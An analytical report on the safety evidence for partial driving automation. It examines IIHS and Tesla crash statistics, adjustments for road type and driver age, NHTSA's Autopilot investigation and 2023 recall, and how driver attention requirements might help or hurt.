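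The table shows the crash rate of cars with partial automation divided by that of cars with only the relevant crash avoidance feature. A value of 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Rogue crashes | Compared with | Highways | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | Automatic braking alone | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Lane departure | Lane departure prevention alone | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |

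The difference was at least as large on slow roads, so something other than the automation probably explains much of it. Better headlights may be one reason. IIHS rated the headlights on many Rogues of that age "poor", and it reports that 2018 and 2019 cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones. The reduction in highway lane departures was larger in the dark than in daylight, which fits this explanation. Buyers who chose the optional system may also have been more careful drivers.

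The automation also may not have been used enough to explain the reduction. To cut rear-end crashes on slow roads by 43%, ProPILOT Assist would have had to be on for at least 43% of the driving in which those crashes would have occurred, even if it prevented every one. Nobody recorded how much Rogue owners used it, but Cicchino cites a trial in which drivers used Volvo's Pilot Assist for only 8% to 20% of their highway miles on average, depending on the version.

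If whatever made these Rogues safer on slow roads also made them safer on highways, a fair test of partial automation is whether they did even better on highways. Their advantage was smaller there. Dividing the highway figure of 0.74 by the slow-road figure of 0.57 gives 1.3, which would mean that partial automation led to 30% more rear-end crashes on highways. The uncertainty is too large to take that as evidence of harm, since a rough 95% interval runs from 17% fewer crashes to twice as many. Cicchino also couldn't separate highway mileage from other mileage. If owners of cars with partial automation did more of their driving on highways, their highway crash rate would look too high and their slow-road rate too low, which could hide a real benefit.

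For the BMWs, Cicchino left out rear-end crashes because of the difference in automatic braking. Their rate of highway lane-departure crashes was 11% lower with partial automation than with lane departure prevention alone, but the confidence interval runs from 32% lower to 17% higher.

IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats, which are conveniences with no safety role. The studies support only the weaker claim that nobody has demonstrated a safety benefit. Suppose BMW owners used the system for a fifth of their highway driving. Their crash rate would fall by 10% if the system halved their risk while it was on, and rise by 10% if it raised that risk by half. Both changes are within the confidence interval, so a study like this could easily miss either effect.

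The possible benefit of partial automation is also small nationwide. Cicchino reports that in 2021 only 6% of US police-reported crashes were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstate highways, and automatic braking already prevents many of the rear-end crashes.

### Are newer systems better?

The Nissan and BMW systems date from 2013 to 2019, and both required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Newer systems may work better, but there is little independent evidence that they do.

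Cicchino describes a 2022 study in which Leslie and colleagues compared highway crashes in GM cars with and without Super Cruise, which monitors drivers by camera, and found no meaningful difference. Low use would also have diluted any effect in that study. In a later study of Super Cruise owners, 28% of the equipped cars never used the system. The later study also found that hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions, which is encouraging but isn't direct evidence of fewer crashes.

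HLDI (2025) studied newer cars, Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. Bundles with more advanced features were generally associated with larger reductions in claims. But none of the features it compared was a lane-centering system, so the study didn't measure the effect of partial automation. Koopman (2025) reports in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that GM claims no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles with Super Cruise. A count of at-fault crashes depends on who assigns the fault and can't be compared with ordinary crash rates.

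### Tesla's headline figures

Tesla publishes far more about crashes with partial automation than any other carmaker. According to Electrek, its safety page in 2026 listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, an eightfold difference.

The cars report crashes to Tesla automatically. A collision is major if an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as a seat-belt tensioner, deploys. Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it.

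Tesla calculates the US average from government estimates of total miles driven and of vehicles involved in crashes where at least one car was towed. Many such crashes don't set off an airbag, so the method counts only the more severe crashes for Tesla and a broader set for everyone else.

In 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, announced that Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed had fallen by almost 40% after the company added automatic steering. Independent analysts sued for the underlying data and found problems in the mileage records. They concluded in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* that the claim was not well-founded.

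Cicchino's results show how much a comparison group matters, and several other differences affect Tesla's:

- **Crash definition.** Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid an earlier Tesla comparison for Reuters (2026) using airbag crashes on both sides. Tesla's claimed tenfold advantage fell to about threefold.
- **Vehicle age.** Reuters gives the average age of a Tesla as 4.1 years and that of a US vehicle as 12.8 years. Many of the older vehicles lack automatic braking.
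- **Driver age.** Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, used a survey in which under 1% of Tesla owners were younger than 25, compared with 12% of licensed US drivers. Drivers that young crash about twice as often per mile as the average. Adjusting for age raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%.
- **Missing crashes.** A violent crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data.

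Many crashes are never reported to the police, so government estimates understate how often the average vehicle crashes. This flaw makes Tesla look worse by comparison, though the undercount is probably smaller for crashes in which a vehicle is towed.

If Benedetti's correction applies equally to the current figures, the eightfold difference shrinks to between twofold and threefold. That is close to the difference between supervised and manual driving within Tesla's fleet. The within-fleet comparison is more useful because it uses the same crash definition and reporting equipment for both kinds of driving.

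### Adjusting for the type of road

People use Full Self-Driving disproportionately on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dataset prepared for its application to sell the system in Europe, is detailed enough to correct for this. It covers North America from January to October 2025. Tesla audited the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

Teslas using Full Self-Driving had 382 major collisions in 1,912 million miles, or one every 5.0 million. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic braking, had 12,668 in 24,990 million miles, or one every 2.0 million. On these totals, the rate of major collisions was 61% lower with Full Self-Driving. But 63% of the Full Self-Driving miles were on highways, compared with 46% of the manual miles.

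An analyst can adjust for this by multiplying the manual crash rate on each type of road by the miles driven there with Full Self-Driving. The sum across road types is the number of collisions that manual driving would have produced on the same mix of roads.

| Road type | Full Self-Driving miles (millions) | Manual collisions per million miles | Expected collisions | Actual collisions with Full Self-Driving |
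|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 0.213 | 257 | 142 |
| Arterial (major through road) | 201 | 0.459 | 92 | 29 |
| Urban collector | 423 | 0.760 | 321 | 162 |
| Local access | 82 | 0.999 | 82 | 49 |
| Total | 1,912 | | 752 | 382 |

After adjusting for road type, Full Self-Driving had 49% fewer major collisions than expected (382 compared with 752). Road type accounts for some of the original 61% difference, but most of it remains and is too large to be due to chance.

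On highways alone, the reduction is 45%. Koopman got almost the same result from figures Tesla published in November 2025. Cars using Full Self-Driving went 8.9 million miles between major collisions, compared with 5 million for cars driven manually with active safety features. That ratio of 1.8 is far below the sevenfold advantage Tesla was advertising.

Noah Goodall's adjustment of older data had a much larger effect. Between 2018 and early 2021, Autopilot's reported crash rate was on average 43% lower than that of manually driven Teslas with active safety features. But about 93% of Autopilot miles were on fast roads, compared with 30% of manual miles. Goodall had no breakdown of Tesla's crashes by road, so he used one from a large study of ordinary drivers, who crashed about twice as often per mile off freeways as on them. After the adjustment, Autopilot's crash rate was on average 10%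 lower than the manual rate, and in two of the 11 quarters it was higher.

### Could the remaining difference be due to something else?

Driving conditions vary widely within each type of road. Tesla acknowledges that its comparison does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was, and that these may influence when people switch the system on. Earlier studies of commuters found that drivers used automation less in difficult conditions. Koopman adds that low sun can make Full Self-Driving switch off, so some dangerous driving counts as manual.

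Such choices could explain the whole difference only if drivers used the system at times when manual driving on the same type of road is about half as risky as usual. That is a large effect, but differences between drivers, which Tesla's table doesn't adjust for, could contribute to it. In Cicchino's analysis of the Rogues, drivers under 25 had about two and a half times as many highway rear-end crashes per mile as those aged 25 to 64.

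The cars in the two groups may also differ. The Full Self-Driving figures come only from Teslas with the Hardware 4 computer. Tesla describes no such restriction for the manual group, which appears to include older cars with less capable safety features.

Critics also object to the five-second rule. NHTSA requires carmakers to report crashes if a system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, because a driver may take over from a failing system and crash some time later. The objection is fair, but the rule is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because it would have to exclude about 370 major collisions, almost as many as Tesla counted.

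Koopman concluded that the November 2025 report provided no useful information about the system's safety. The later figures by road type are more informative. They make it unlikely that supervised driving is much more dangerous than manual driving in the conditions where people use it, but they don't show that switching the system on would halve a given driver's risk.

Outsiders also can't check the underlying records, which matters because in January 2023 Tesla revised its published crash rates going back to 2018. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compares the old and new versions.

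For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla originally reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and about twice as many, 48.8, in manual driving with active safety features. The rate in manual driving without those features was 102.2. After the revision, Autopilot's rate was 21.6 and the rate for a single manual category was 101.6, almost five times as high.

The combined manual rate should have been close to 48.8, because automatic braking turns on at the start of every drive and most drivers leave it on. Tesla said it had removed duplicates and events in which no restraint deployed, but Goodall could not explain the change using the published information. Tesla may have used an unusual definition of active safety features or left out some of the data.

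In a June 2026 letter, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had independently evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them. They also asked about the five-second rule and crashes that destroy the car's reporting equipment (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). NHTSA had earlier referred Reuters' questions about the safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment.

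Tesla has since made a similar claim in Europe, announcing 5.2 times fewer collisions with Full Self-Driving than in manual driving, based on 65 million kilometers in five countries (Thai, 2026). At the system's North American rate, that distance would produce only about eight major collisions, so a ratio for such collisions would be very uncertain.

### Why federal incident reports don't give a crash rate

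Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes involving partial automation. By December 2025, Tesla accounted for 2,439 of these reports, about 85% of the total, but that doesn't mean its system is more dangerous than the others.

The number of reports a company files depends on three things:

reports = miles driven × crashes per mile × share of crashes the company learns about

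NHTSA collects the reports but does not require companies to say how many miles their systems drove. The third factor also varies, because Tesla's cars report crashes automatically, while Ford learned of its two fatal BlueCruise crashes from others.

Tesla filed between five and six times as many reports as all other companies combined. If its customers drove three times as many miles with partial automation as everyone else's, and it learned of twice as large a share of their crashes, it would file six times as many reports even with the same crash rate. These multipliers are invented, but nobody can rank the systems without the real ones, because a company that made no effort to find out about crashes would file few reports and look safest.

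The reports can still reveal a dangerous pattern, such as repeated collisions with parked emergency vehicles, and NHTSA describes them as an early warning of defects. Tesla withholds many details as confidential business information, which makes the reports less useful even for that purpose. The senators asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, road type and operating conditions, which would make it possible to calculate crash rates.

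### The machine and its supervisor

The crash rate of partly automated cars, however accurate, measures the car and its driver together. Tesla attributes its collision figures partly to drivers who take over and to the monitoring that keeps them engaged. A driverless car's crash rate measures the machine's performance much more directly.

As before, the car misses *H* dangerous hazards and the driver handles a share *q* of them, which leaves (1 − *q*)*H* crashes. If we ignore crashes that neither the car nor its driver could have prevented, Tesla's figure of about one major collision per 5 million miles could mean that the car misses one dangerous hazard every 2.5 million miles and the driver catches half of them, or that it misses one every 50,000 miles and the driver catches 99%. Without a driver to catch them, crashes would double in the first case and rise a hundredfold in the second.

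Suppose the software misses *H* hazards, and drivers catch a share *q*₁ of them with an attention requirement and *q*₀ without it. The requirement then prevents (*q*₁ − *q*₀)*H* crashes. Tesla's figures don't include drivers who used the same software without the requirement, so they can't be used to estimate *q*₀.

Changes over time have the same problem. Between 2024 and 2025, major collisions per mile with Full Self-Driving fell by 43% on urban collector roads. Tesla attributes this to better software, which would lower *H*. The same fall could also have come from drivers supervising more closely, which would raise *q*.

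## Have crashes fallen where attention rules were tightened?

No published study appears to have measured whether crashes fell where attention rules were tightened. The best opportunity came in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's attention checks. The federal regulator soon counted 20 crashes in cars that had the new software, but it has not published the mileage needed to turn that count into a crash rate. Trials in truck fleets show that monitoring drivers can reduce risky events, but those truckers were driving manually, and their employers followed up on what the monitors recorded.

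### What investigators found before the recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets aside 489 of them, mostly because the evidence was thin, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. The remaining 467 were of three types:

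- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path.
- In 145, the car lost its grip, for example on a wet road.
- In 111, the driver seems to have switched off the automated steering by accident while cruise control stayed on.

Attention to the road matters most in the frontal crashes. A car that loses its grip usually leaves its lane almost at once, so even an attentive driver has little time to respond. In the third type, drivers overrode the automated steering and may not have realized that they were now steering. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override.

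NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of the frontal crashes: at least 10 seconds in 19, 5 to 10 seconds in 40, 2 to 5 seconds in 42, and less than 2 seconds in 8. Investigators could tell how the driver responded in 135 incidents. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of these, and steered that late or not at all in 78%.

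These drivers crashed after satisfying Autopilot's attention checks, which is strong evidence that the checks let inattentive people keep using the system. It is weaker evidence of how many crashes a stricter check would prevent. In the 59 crashes where the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, a driver who looked up would probably have had enough time to avoid it. In the 42 where it was visible for two to five seconds, looking up might not have been enough, because even drivers who were watching the road in the Volvo track experiments sometimes crashed with that much warning. Investigators also had no record of the hazards that drivers handled successfully.

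NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak attention checks with a system that encouraged drivers to rely on it. NHTSA also found that Autopilot resisted manual steering, which could discourage drivers from staying involved.

### What the recall changed

Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but would carry out a recall to resolve the investigation. Owners received the remedy as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes the remedy's five parts.

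| Problem | Change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers unsure whether Autopilot is steering | Optional single-pull activation; accidentally overriding the steering then also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already on the road; drivers can change the setting, even while moving |
| Use away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls, such as stop signs | Autopilot still works on these roads |
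| Drivers disengaging as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring just after activation | Tesla later changed the sensitivity of this check |
| Repeated inattention | One-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns of Autopilot | Affects only repeat offenders |
| Alerts too easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

The suspension would probably affect few drivers. If each lockout in the month-long study of new Autopilot users had counted as a forced shutdown, only one of the 14 drivers would have reached three, the lower threshold for suspension. The threat of suspension could still make other drivers more careful.

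NHTSA also tested a car with its cabin camera covered and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. A driver who blocks the camera may therefore avoid much of the stricter monitoring.

Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer, thought Tesla had done as little as it could get away with, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. The limitations in the table partly support that view, but a modest change can still prevent crashes.

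### The crashes afterwards

On the day it closed its investigation, NHTSA opened a second one, RQ24-009, into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives several reasons for doubt, including 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. These included crashes of the same three types as before.

Even a very effective remedy would leave some crashes, so the 20 crashes don't show that this one failed. The table compares them with the last group of crashes that NHTSA reviewed before the recall, and the counts seem to reflect a large improvement.

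| Crash type | August 2022 to August 2023 | Updated cars, December 2023 to April 2024 | Approximate change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 68 | 9 | −60% |
| Loss of grip | 92 | 6 | −80% |
| Accidental override | 56 | 5 | −75% |
| Total | 216 | 20 | −75% |

Frontal crashes fell the least, though they should have fallen the most if drivers had become more attentive. Loss-of-grip crashes fell the most, even though they depend less on attention and would be expected to be common in winter. A separate Tesla update to reduce hydroplaning may explain some of that fall. An incomplete count probably also contributed to the drop in all three types. NHTSA called its analysis preliminary, and not every car had the update yet. With only 20 crashes, the differences between types could also be due to chance.

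The figures also don't include miles driven. If annoyed drivers used Autopilot half as much after the recall, crashes with Autopilot on would fall by about half even with no change in the risk per mile. Some of those crashes would happen in manual driving instead.

NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing information, including weekly mileage with and without the remedy. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted the percentage of crashes that each of the five changes would prevent. Tesla sent its first response in July 2024 and requested confidentiality for all of it, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). In August, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla another week to answer a question about its use of human factors research, the study of how people interact with machines. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion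 by early December 2026.

### Tighter in some ways, looser in others

The recall was one of several changes to Tesla's attention requirement, not all of which made it stricter. Around the start of 2023, someone on Twitter suggested that drivers with more than 10,000 miles of Full Self-Driving experience should no longer get reminders to hold the wheel. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed and said an update was coming. NHTSA looked into the plan, according to *NHTSA looking into Tesla’s possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023).

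Experience with an automated system is a poor reason to relax attention checks, because even 10,000 trouble-free miles are weak evidence that the system is safe, and drivers in several studies became less attentive as they got used to automation.

In 2024, Tesla replaced steering torque with the cabin camera as the main check on driver attention in Full Self-Driving. This tightened the requirement for drivers who held the wheel while reading a phone, but loosened it for those who watched the road with both hands in their lap. The change was probably an improvement overall, at least when the camera had a clear view of the driver's eyes, because gaze is a better guide to attention than steering torque.

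In November 2025, Musk told shareholders that Tesla was almost ready to let people text while using Full Self-Driving. In December, a user on X asked whether the latest version allowed it, and Musk replied that it did, depending on the surrounding traffic. Texting while driving was still illegal in most US states.

A limit that varies with traffic makes some sense, because drivers have more spare attention on a quiet road. But the car would set that limit based on the traffic it detects. If it fails to detect a stalled truck, it may allow texting just when the driver needs to look up.

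Tesla also began prompting drivers who appear drowsy to "stay focused with FSD". In a September 2026 letter, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote that this raised "a fundamentally different safety question" from whether the camera works, Popa reported. He also asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera obstructed or the driver wearing sunglasses or a hat, according to Claims Journal.

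In written questions to Tesla, NHTSA asked how the company reconciled offering Full Self-Driving to drowsy drivers with manuals that told drivers to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel. It warned that the feature could promote Full Self-Driving to people who were drowsy or otherwise impaired.

The best argument for the prompt is that some tired people will keep driving regardless of any message from the car, and a car that stays in its lane could be safer for them than manual driving. But the prompt gives a tired person a monitoring task, which people do badly even when rested, and it may persuade some to continue when they would otherwise have stopped, which adds risk. Those who would have kept driving anyway benefit only if they crash less often per mile while supervising the car than they would while driving manually. Nobody has published figures for either group.

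Tesla's own crash rates can't separate the effects of these changes, because the driving software was changing at the same time.

### What happened in truck fleets

The closest controlled evidence comes from companies that put monitoring devices in their trucks. In *Use of a video monitoring approach to reduce at-risk driving behaviors in commercial vehicle operations* (2011), Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski studied drivers at two US trucking companies for 17 weeks. A device in the cab saved video when it sensed a sudden maneuver, such as hard braking or swerving. For the first four weeks, it recorded without feedback. For the next 13 weeks, a light showed drivers when it had saved a clip, and safety managers reviewed the clips and coached drivers where necessary.

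Safety-related events per mile fell by more than a third at one company and by about half at the other. These events were mostly risky driving rather than crashes. The study had no group of drivers who went without feedback throughout, so something else could have caused part of the fall.

Hickman and Hanowski introduced the light and the coaching together, so they couldn't tell which one mattered. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors in commercial drivers* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) compared drivers who got only warning lights, drivers who got the lights and coaching from supervisors, and a control group that got neither. Risky driving fell significantly more with lights and coaching than in the control group, but the lights alone made no significant difference.

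Alarms for drowsiness seem to do more by themselves. Fitzharris, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied an Australian truck fleet with cameras that detected signs of fatigue, such as drooping eyelids (*The relative importance of real-time in-cab and external feedback in managing fatigue in real-world commercial transport operations*). The system first recorded without warning the drivers. Once it began to sound an alarm and vibrate when it detected fatigue, fatigue events fell by 66% from the original level. When the company also began contacting drivers about these events as they happened, the reduction reached 95%. Because the stages came one after another, experience or other changes at the company could have caused part of the reduction.

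An alarm can help a driver whose eyes are closing, whereas a light that reports a hard stop comes on only after the stop. In both studies, though, the best results came when another person at the company got involved. Private car owners have no such supervisor, and a week without Autopilot is a much milder penalty than the risk of losing a job.

The trucks also had no partial automation. A trucker who looks away for too long may drift out of the lane and notice the mistake, but a car that steers itself usually stays centered, so the driver can look away repeatedly without any sign of danger. Devices triggered by sudden maneuvers might not work well in such cars. They can detect hard braking, but most of the Tesla drivers in NHTSA's analysis braked late or not at all, so a device might record nothing until the impact.

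### A study that could answer the question

In the most convincing study, a carmaker would use a software update to impose a stricter attention requirement on a randomly chosen half of its cars now and on the rest later. The driving software would have to be identical in both groups, so that any difference in crashes came from the requirement.

Researchers would then compare crashes per mile with the system on, and also crashes over all driving, because a strict check may lead some people to drive manually instead. They should count crashes in which the system switched off shortly before impact, and use the same reporting rules for both groups. If they also recorded gaze, they could see whether any fall in crashes came with more attention to the road.

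Serious crashes are rare, so the study would need a lot of driving. Let *r* be the crash rate under the stricter rule divided by the rate under the old one. If both groups drive the same distance, the group under the old rule needs about

*n* = 7.8 × (1 + 1/*r*) / (ln *r*)²

crashes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table uses Tesla's 2025 figures for Full Self-Driving in North America, which were one major collision per 5 million miles and about 190 million miles per month.

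| True reduction in crashes | Crashes needed under the old rule | Miles needed in both groups | Time at the 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 0.5 billion | 2.6 months |
| 20% | 354 | 3.5 billion | 1.5 years |
| 10% | 1,491 | 15 billion | 6.5 years |

Tesla could quickly detect a large effect on crashes, but a university that lent cars to a few dozen drivers could not. Even Tesla would find it hard to detect a 10% reduction, although it could shorten the study by including less serious crashes or by waiting to start it until more people use the system.

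The 2023 recall came close to this design by accident, because Tesla released the remedy in stages. Cars with a cabin camera and newer computers got it first, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, and other cars got it later. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows 1.82 million cars with the remedy in the first quarter of 2024 and 2.01 million, or 99% of the total, by the end of 2025. Researchers could compare the change in crash rates among cars that got the remedy early with the change over the same weeks among cars still waiting for it.

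This would be weaker evidence than a randomized study because the early cars were newer and the remedy depended on the car's hardware. Tesla also released other safety updates around the same time, which could have reduced crashes in one group more than in the other.

Even this comparison requires mileage and crash counts for each software version. NHTSA requested both, along with the number of warnings and the time between the last warning and each crash. Outside researchers have only Tesla's published averages and the federal incident reports, which don't include mileage.

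## When could requiring attention add little or do harm?

Requiring attention adds little when the car rarely needs its driver, or when the driver could not have prevented a crash. It can do harm if it leads drivers to take over when they should have left the car alone, or to drive manually when the car would have driven more safely. A simple model shows how large these effects would have to be.

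Per million miles, let *L* be the number of situations that would end in a crash if nobody intervened, *c* the share of them that the supervising driver catches, and *m* the number of crashes the driver causes by intervening. (*L* and *c* do the same work as *H* and *q* did earlier. *L* and *m* no longer stand for the length of a glance and the time a maneuver takes.) The crash rate is

*L*(1 − *c*) + *m*

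Suppose at first that drivers never cause a crash by intervening, so *m* is zero. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Car | *L* | *c* | Crashes | Crashes the driver prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 10 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Ten times better | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A hundred times better | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The second car makes a tenth as many dangerous mistakes as the first but crashes 20% more often, because its driver misses 60% of the mistakes, compared with 5% for the first car's driver. The third car is the safest even though its driver hardly helps.

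The second car still needs an attentive driver. With nobody supervising, it would crash once per million miles instead of 0.6 times. If a stricter attention requirement raised *c* from 0.4 to 0.6, it would prevent another 0.2 crashes per million miles, a third of those that still happen with supervision. Raising *c* by the same amount in the third car would prevent only one crash every 50 million miles, so even a small drawback could outweigh the benefit.

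### Does supervision worsen faster than the car improves?

Phil Koopman has argued for years that something like the case in the second row can happen. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) argued that safety drivers in test cars find it harder to keep the car safe as the automation matures. They suggested that a similar analysis could apply to highly capable production cars.

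In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman makes the argument about cars that people can buy. If a car stops at only half of all stop signs, its driver will be ready to brake at every one or will stop using the system. But if the car has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly any driver will be ready to brake when it runs the thousandth.

Koopman expects drivers to learn this separately for each thing the car does. Someone whose car handles traffic lights well but makes mistakes at stop signs will relax at the lights and stay alert at the signs. If so, *c* is an average over many kinds of error, and drivers are best at catching the kinds they have seen before. Engineers are likely to fix those first, since they are the most common. That leaves the errors drivers don't expect, so *c* could fall as the car improves, even if drivers watch the road as much as ever.

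A driver's attention makes no difference to some of the automated system's errors. Koopman's examples are a sudden swerve, and braking or acceleration too abrupt for an ordinary driver to counteract. He considers these design defects that the carmaker has to fix.

There is good evidence that reliable automation makes people complacent, and experienced users have noticed it in themselves. An Electrek writer who had warned about complacency for over a decade reported in June 2026 that he now often drove hundreds of miles without intervening and was becoming complacent too. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, Krikorian (2026) uses his own crash with Full Self-Driving to argue that near-perfect performance makes drivers less vigilant.

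But complacency produces the result in the second row only if the share of errors that drivers miss grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks. In the example, the share grows twelvefold while the errors fall tenfold. No published study appears to have followed drivers through successive versions of a system to see whether this happens. The flight simulator experiments on complacency compared constant with varying reliability, so they did not test this.

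Full Self-Driving's major collision rate on urban collector roads fell 43% between 2024 and 2025. If the software improved over that time, as Tesla says, the fall is some evidence that drivers' supervision has not so far worsened enough to cancel the improvement. However, the people and cars using the system also changed, and later versions could still make drivers careless before the software is good enough to drive unsupervised.

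Tesla's record monthly crash count does not by itself show that drivers are becoming more complacent, because it is not a crash rate and people have been driving much farther with the company's partial automation on. Tesla reported 207 crashes involving the system in May 2026, its highest monthly total, and Electrek presented the figure in July as a sign of growing complacency. Anderson's *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes* explains that the federal reporting rules cover serious crashes, such as those in which an airbag deploys, someone is injured or a car needs towing. Tesla reports about 4.5 times as many miles with Full Self-Driving in 2025 as in 2024. If mileage grew that much again, the monthly count could double while the crash rate fell by more than half.

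### How many of the car's errors do drivers catch?

Nobody outside the carmakers can estimate *L* or *c* well. Electrek's June article cites data suggesting that a recent version of Full Self-Driving goes a couple of thousand miles between critical interventions (takeovers that seem necessary for safety), or about 500 interventions per million miles. Tesla's figures for 2025 show about 0.2 major collisions per million miles despite supervision.

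Combining the two gives very different answers, depending on how many of those interventions prevented a major collision.

| Interventions that prevented a major collision | *L* | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| All | 500.2 | 99.96% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.2 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7 | 71% |

The calculation is rough because it mixes software versions, assumes that *m* is zero and treats every major collision as an error that the driver should have caught. Even so, it shows why counting interventions is not enough. A driver who takes over at a confusing junction usually doesn't find out what the car would have done.

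Experiments avoid this problem by staging a failure that is certain to cause trouble. In the Volvo track experiments, 72% of drivers avoided an obstacle the car would have hit. In the federal track study of attention prompts, when the car drifted out of its lane without a warning, 26 of 49 drivers (53%) took control without being told to. Each result measures *c*, but only for one kind of failure, on a closed track, among people who were new to the car.

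Other studies have tested whether people notice that an automated vehicle is about to make an error. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025) collected 277 clips of automation errors that drivers had posted online. The clips showed bad lane changes and wrong turns (118), unstable steering within the lane (85), sharp braking for an obstacle (55) and traffic violations such as running a red light (19). The researchers showed clips to more than 400 people recruited online, and about two-thirds failed to recognize the risk before the error happened.

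Drivers on the road would not necessarily miss two-thirds of such errors, because the participants were watching videos, could not feel the car move and were in no danger. Some errors also give no sign in advance, but a driver can still correct the car after it starts to swerve. The clips are not a fair sample either, because people tend to post the most striking errors. The researchers call the systems Level 3 but describe drivers who had to monitor the car, so the systems count as partial automation under SAE's definitions.

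Drivers may not know how well they are supervising, and those who feel ready have little reason to welcome an alert. In an experiment at Macquarie University in Australia, people using automation recognized hazards more slowly than people driving manually, but overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond (Downes, 2025, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*).

Tesla reports that its driver monitoring had given a warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes made with Full Self-Driving in North America. Tesla takes this as a sign of high attentiveness, but the figure would also be low if the monitoring missed a lot of inattention. It also doesn't show how often an attentive driver would have stopped a bad lane change.

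*c* also varies between people. The older drivers in Osmonbekov's article may be poor supervisors, but someone with slow reactions may also drive badly without the system. Whether they should use it depends on whether they are safer with it than when driving manually.

### Do strict checks send people back to manual driving?

A requirement can also fail by making the system so annoying that people stop using it. Suppose that stricter checks cut the crash rate with automation on from 1.2 to 1.0 per million miles, while manual driving has a rate of 2.0. If a fraction *d* of the automated miles return to manual driving, the average rate over all those miles is

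(1 − *d*) × 1.0 + *d* × 2.0 = 1.0 + *d*

At *d* = 0.2, the average is back to 1.2. The whole gain is lost once 20% of automated miles return to manual driving.

In general, if the automated crash rate falls from *r*₀ to *r*₁ and the manual rate is *M*, the share that cancels the gain is

*d* = (*r*₀ − *r*₁) / (*M* − *r*₁)

The share of miles that would have to switch from automation to manual driving to cancel the stricter rule's benefit depends heavily on *M*, the rate for that manual driving. If *M* is 6.0, because the drivers who switch are looking at their phones, the share is only 4%. If *M* is 1.2, the same as automation's rate under the old rule, every mile would have to switch. If manual driving is safer than automation under the stricter rule, people who give up on the system add to the benefit.

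Independent studies haven't shown that partial automation is safer than manual driving, so they don't show that *M* is higher than *r*₀. People who warn about this kind of displacement usually assume that *M* is higher.

Elon Musk told investors on a call in January 2025 that there was a "perverse situation" in which people switched to manual driving to check their messages "so the computer doesn't yell at them" (Gerut, 2025, *Elon Musk claims full self driving is so advanced*). He said they steered with their knees, which was much less safe than letting the car drive. He was responding to an analyst who had complained that supervising the system was boring and asked whether Tesla might allow five seconds or so for using a phone.

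Some drivers probably do this, and Musk may well be right about them. If a driver is going to read a message anyway, a car that stays in its lane and brakes for traffic is probably safer than one that does neither. But Musk gave no figures for how many people do it, and he left out the people who put the phone away because the car warns them.

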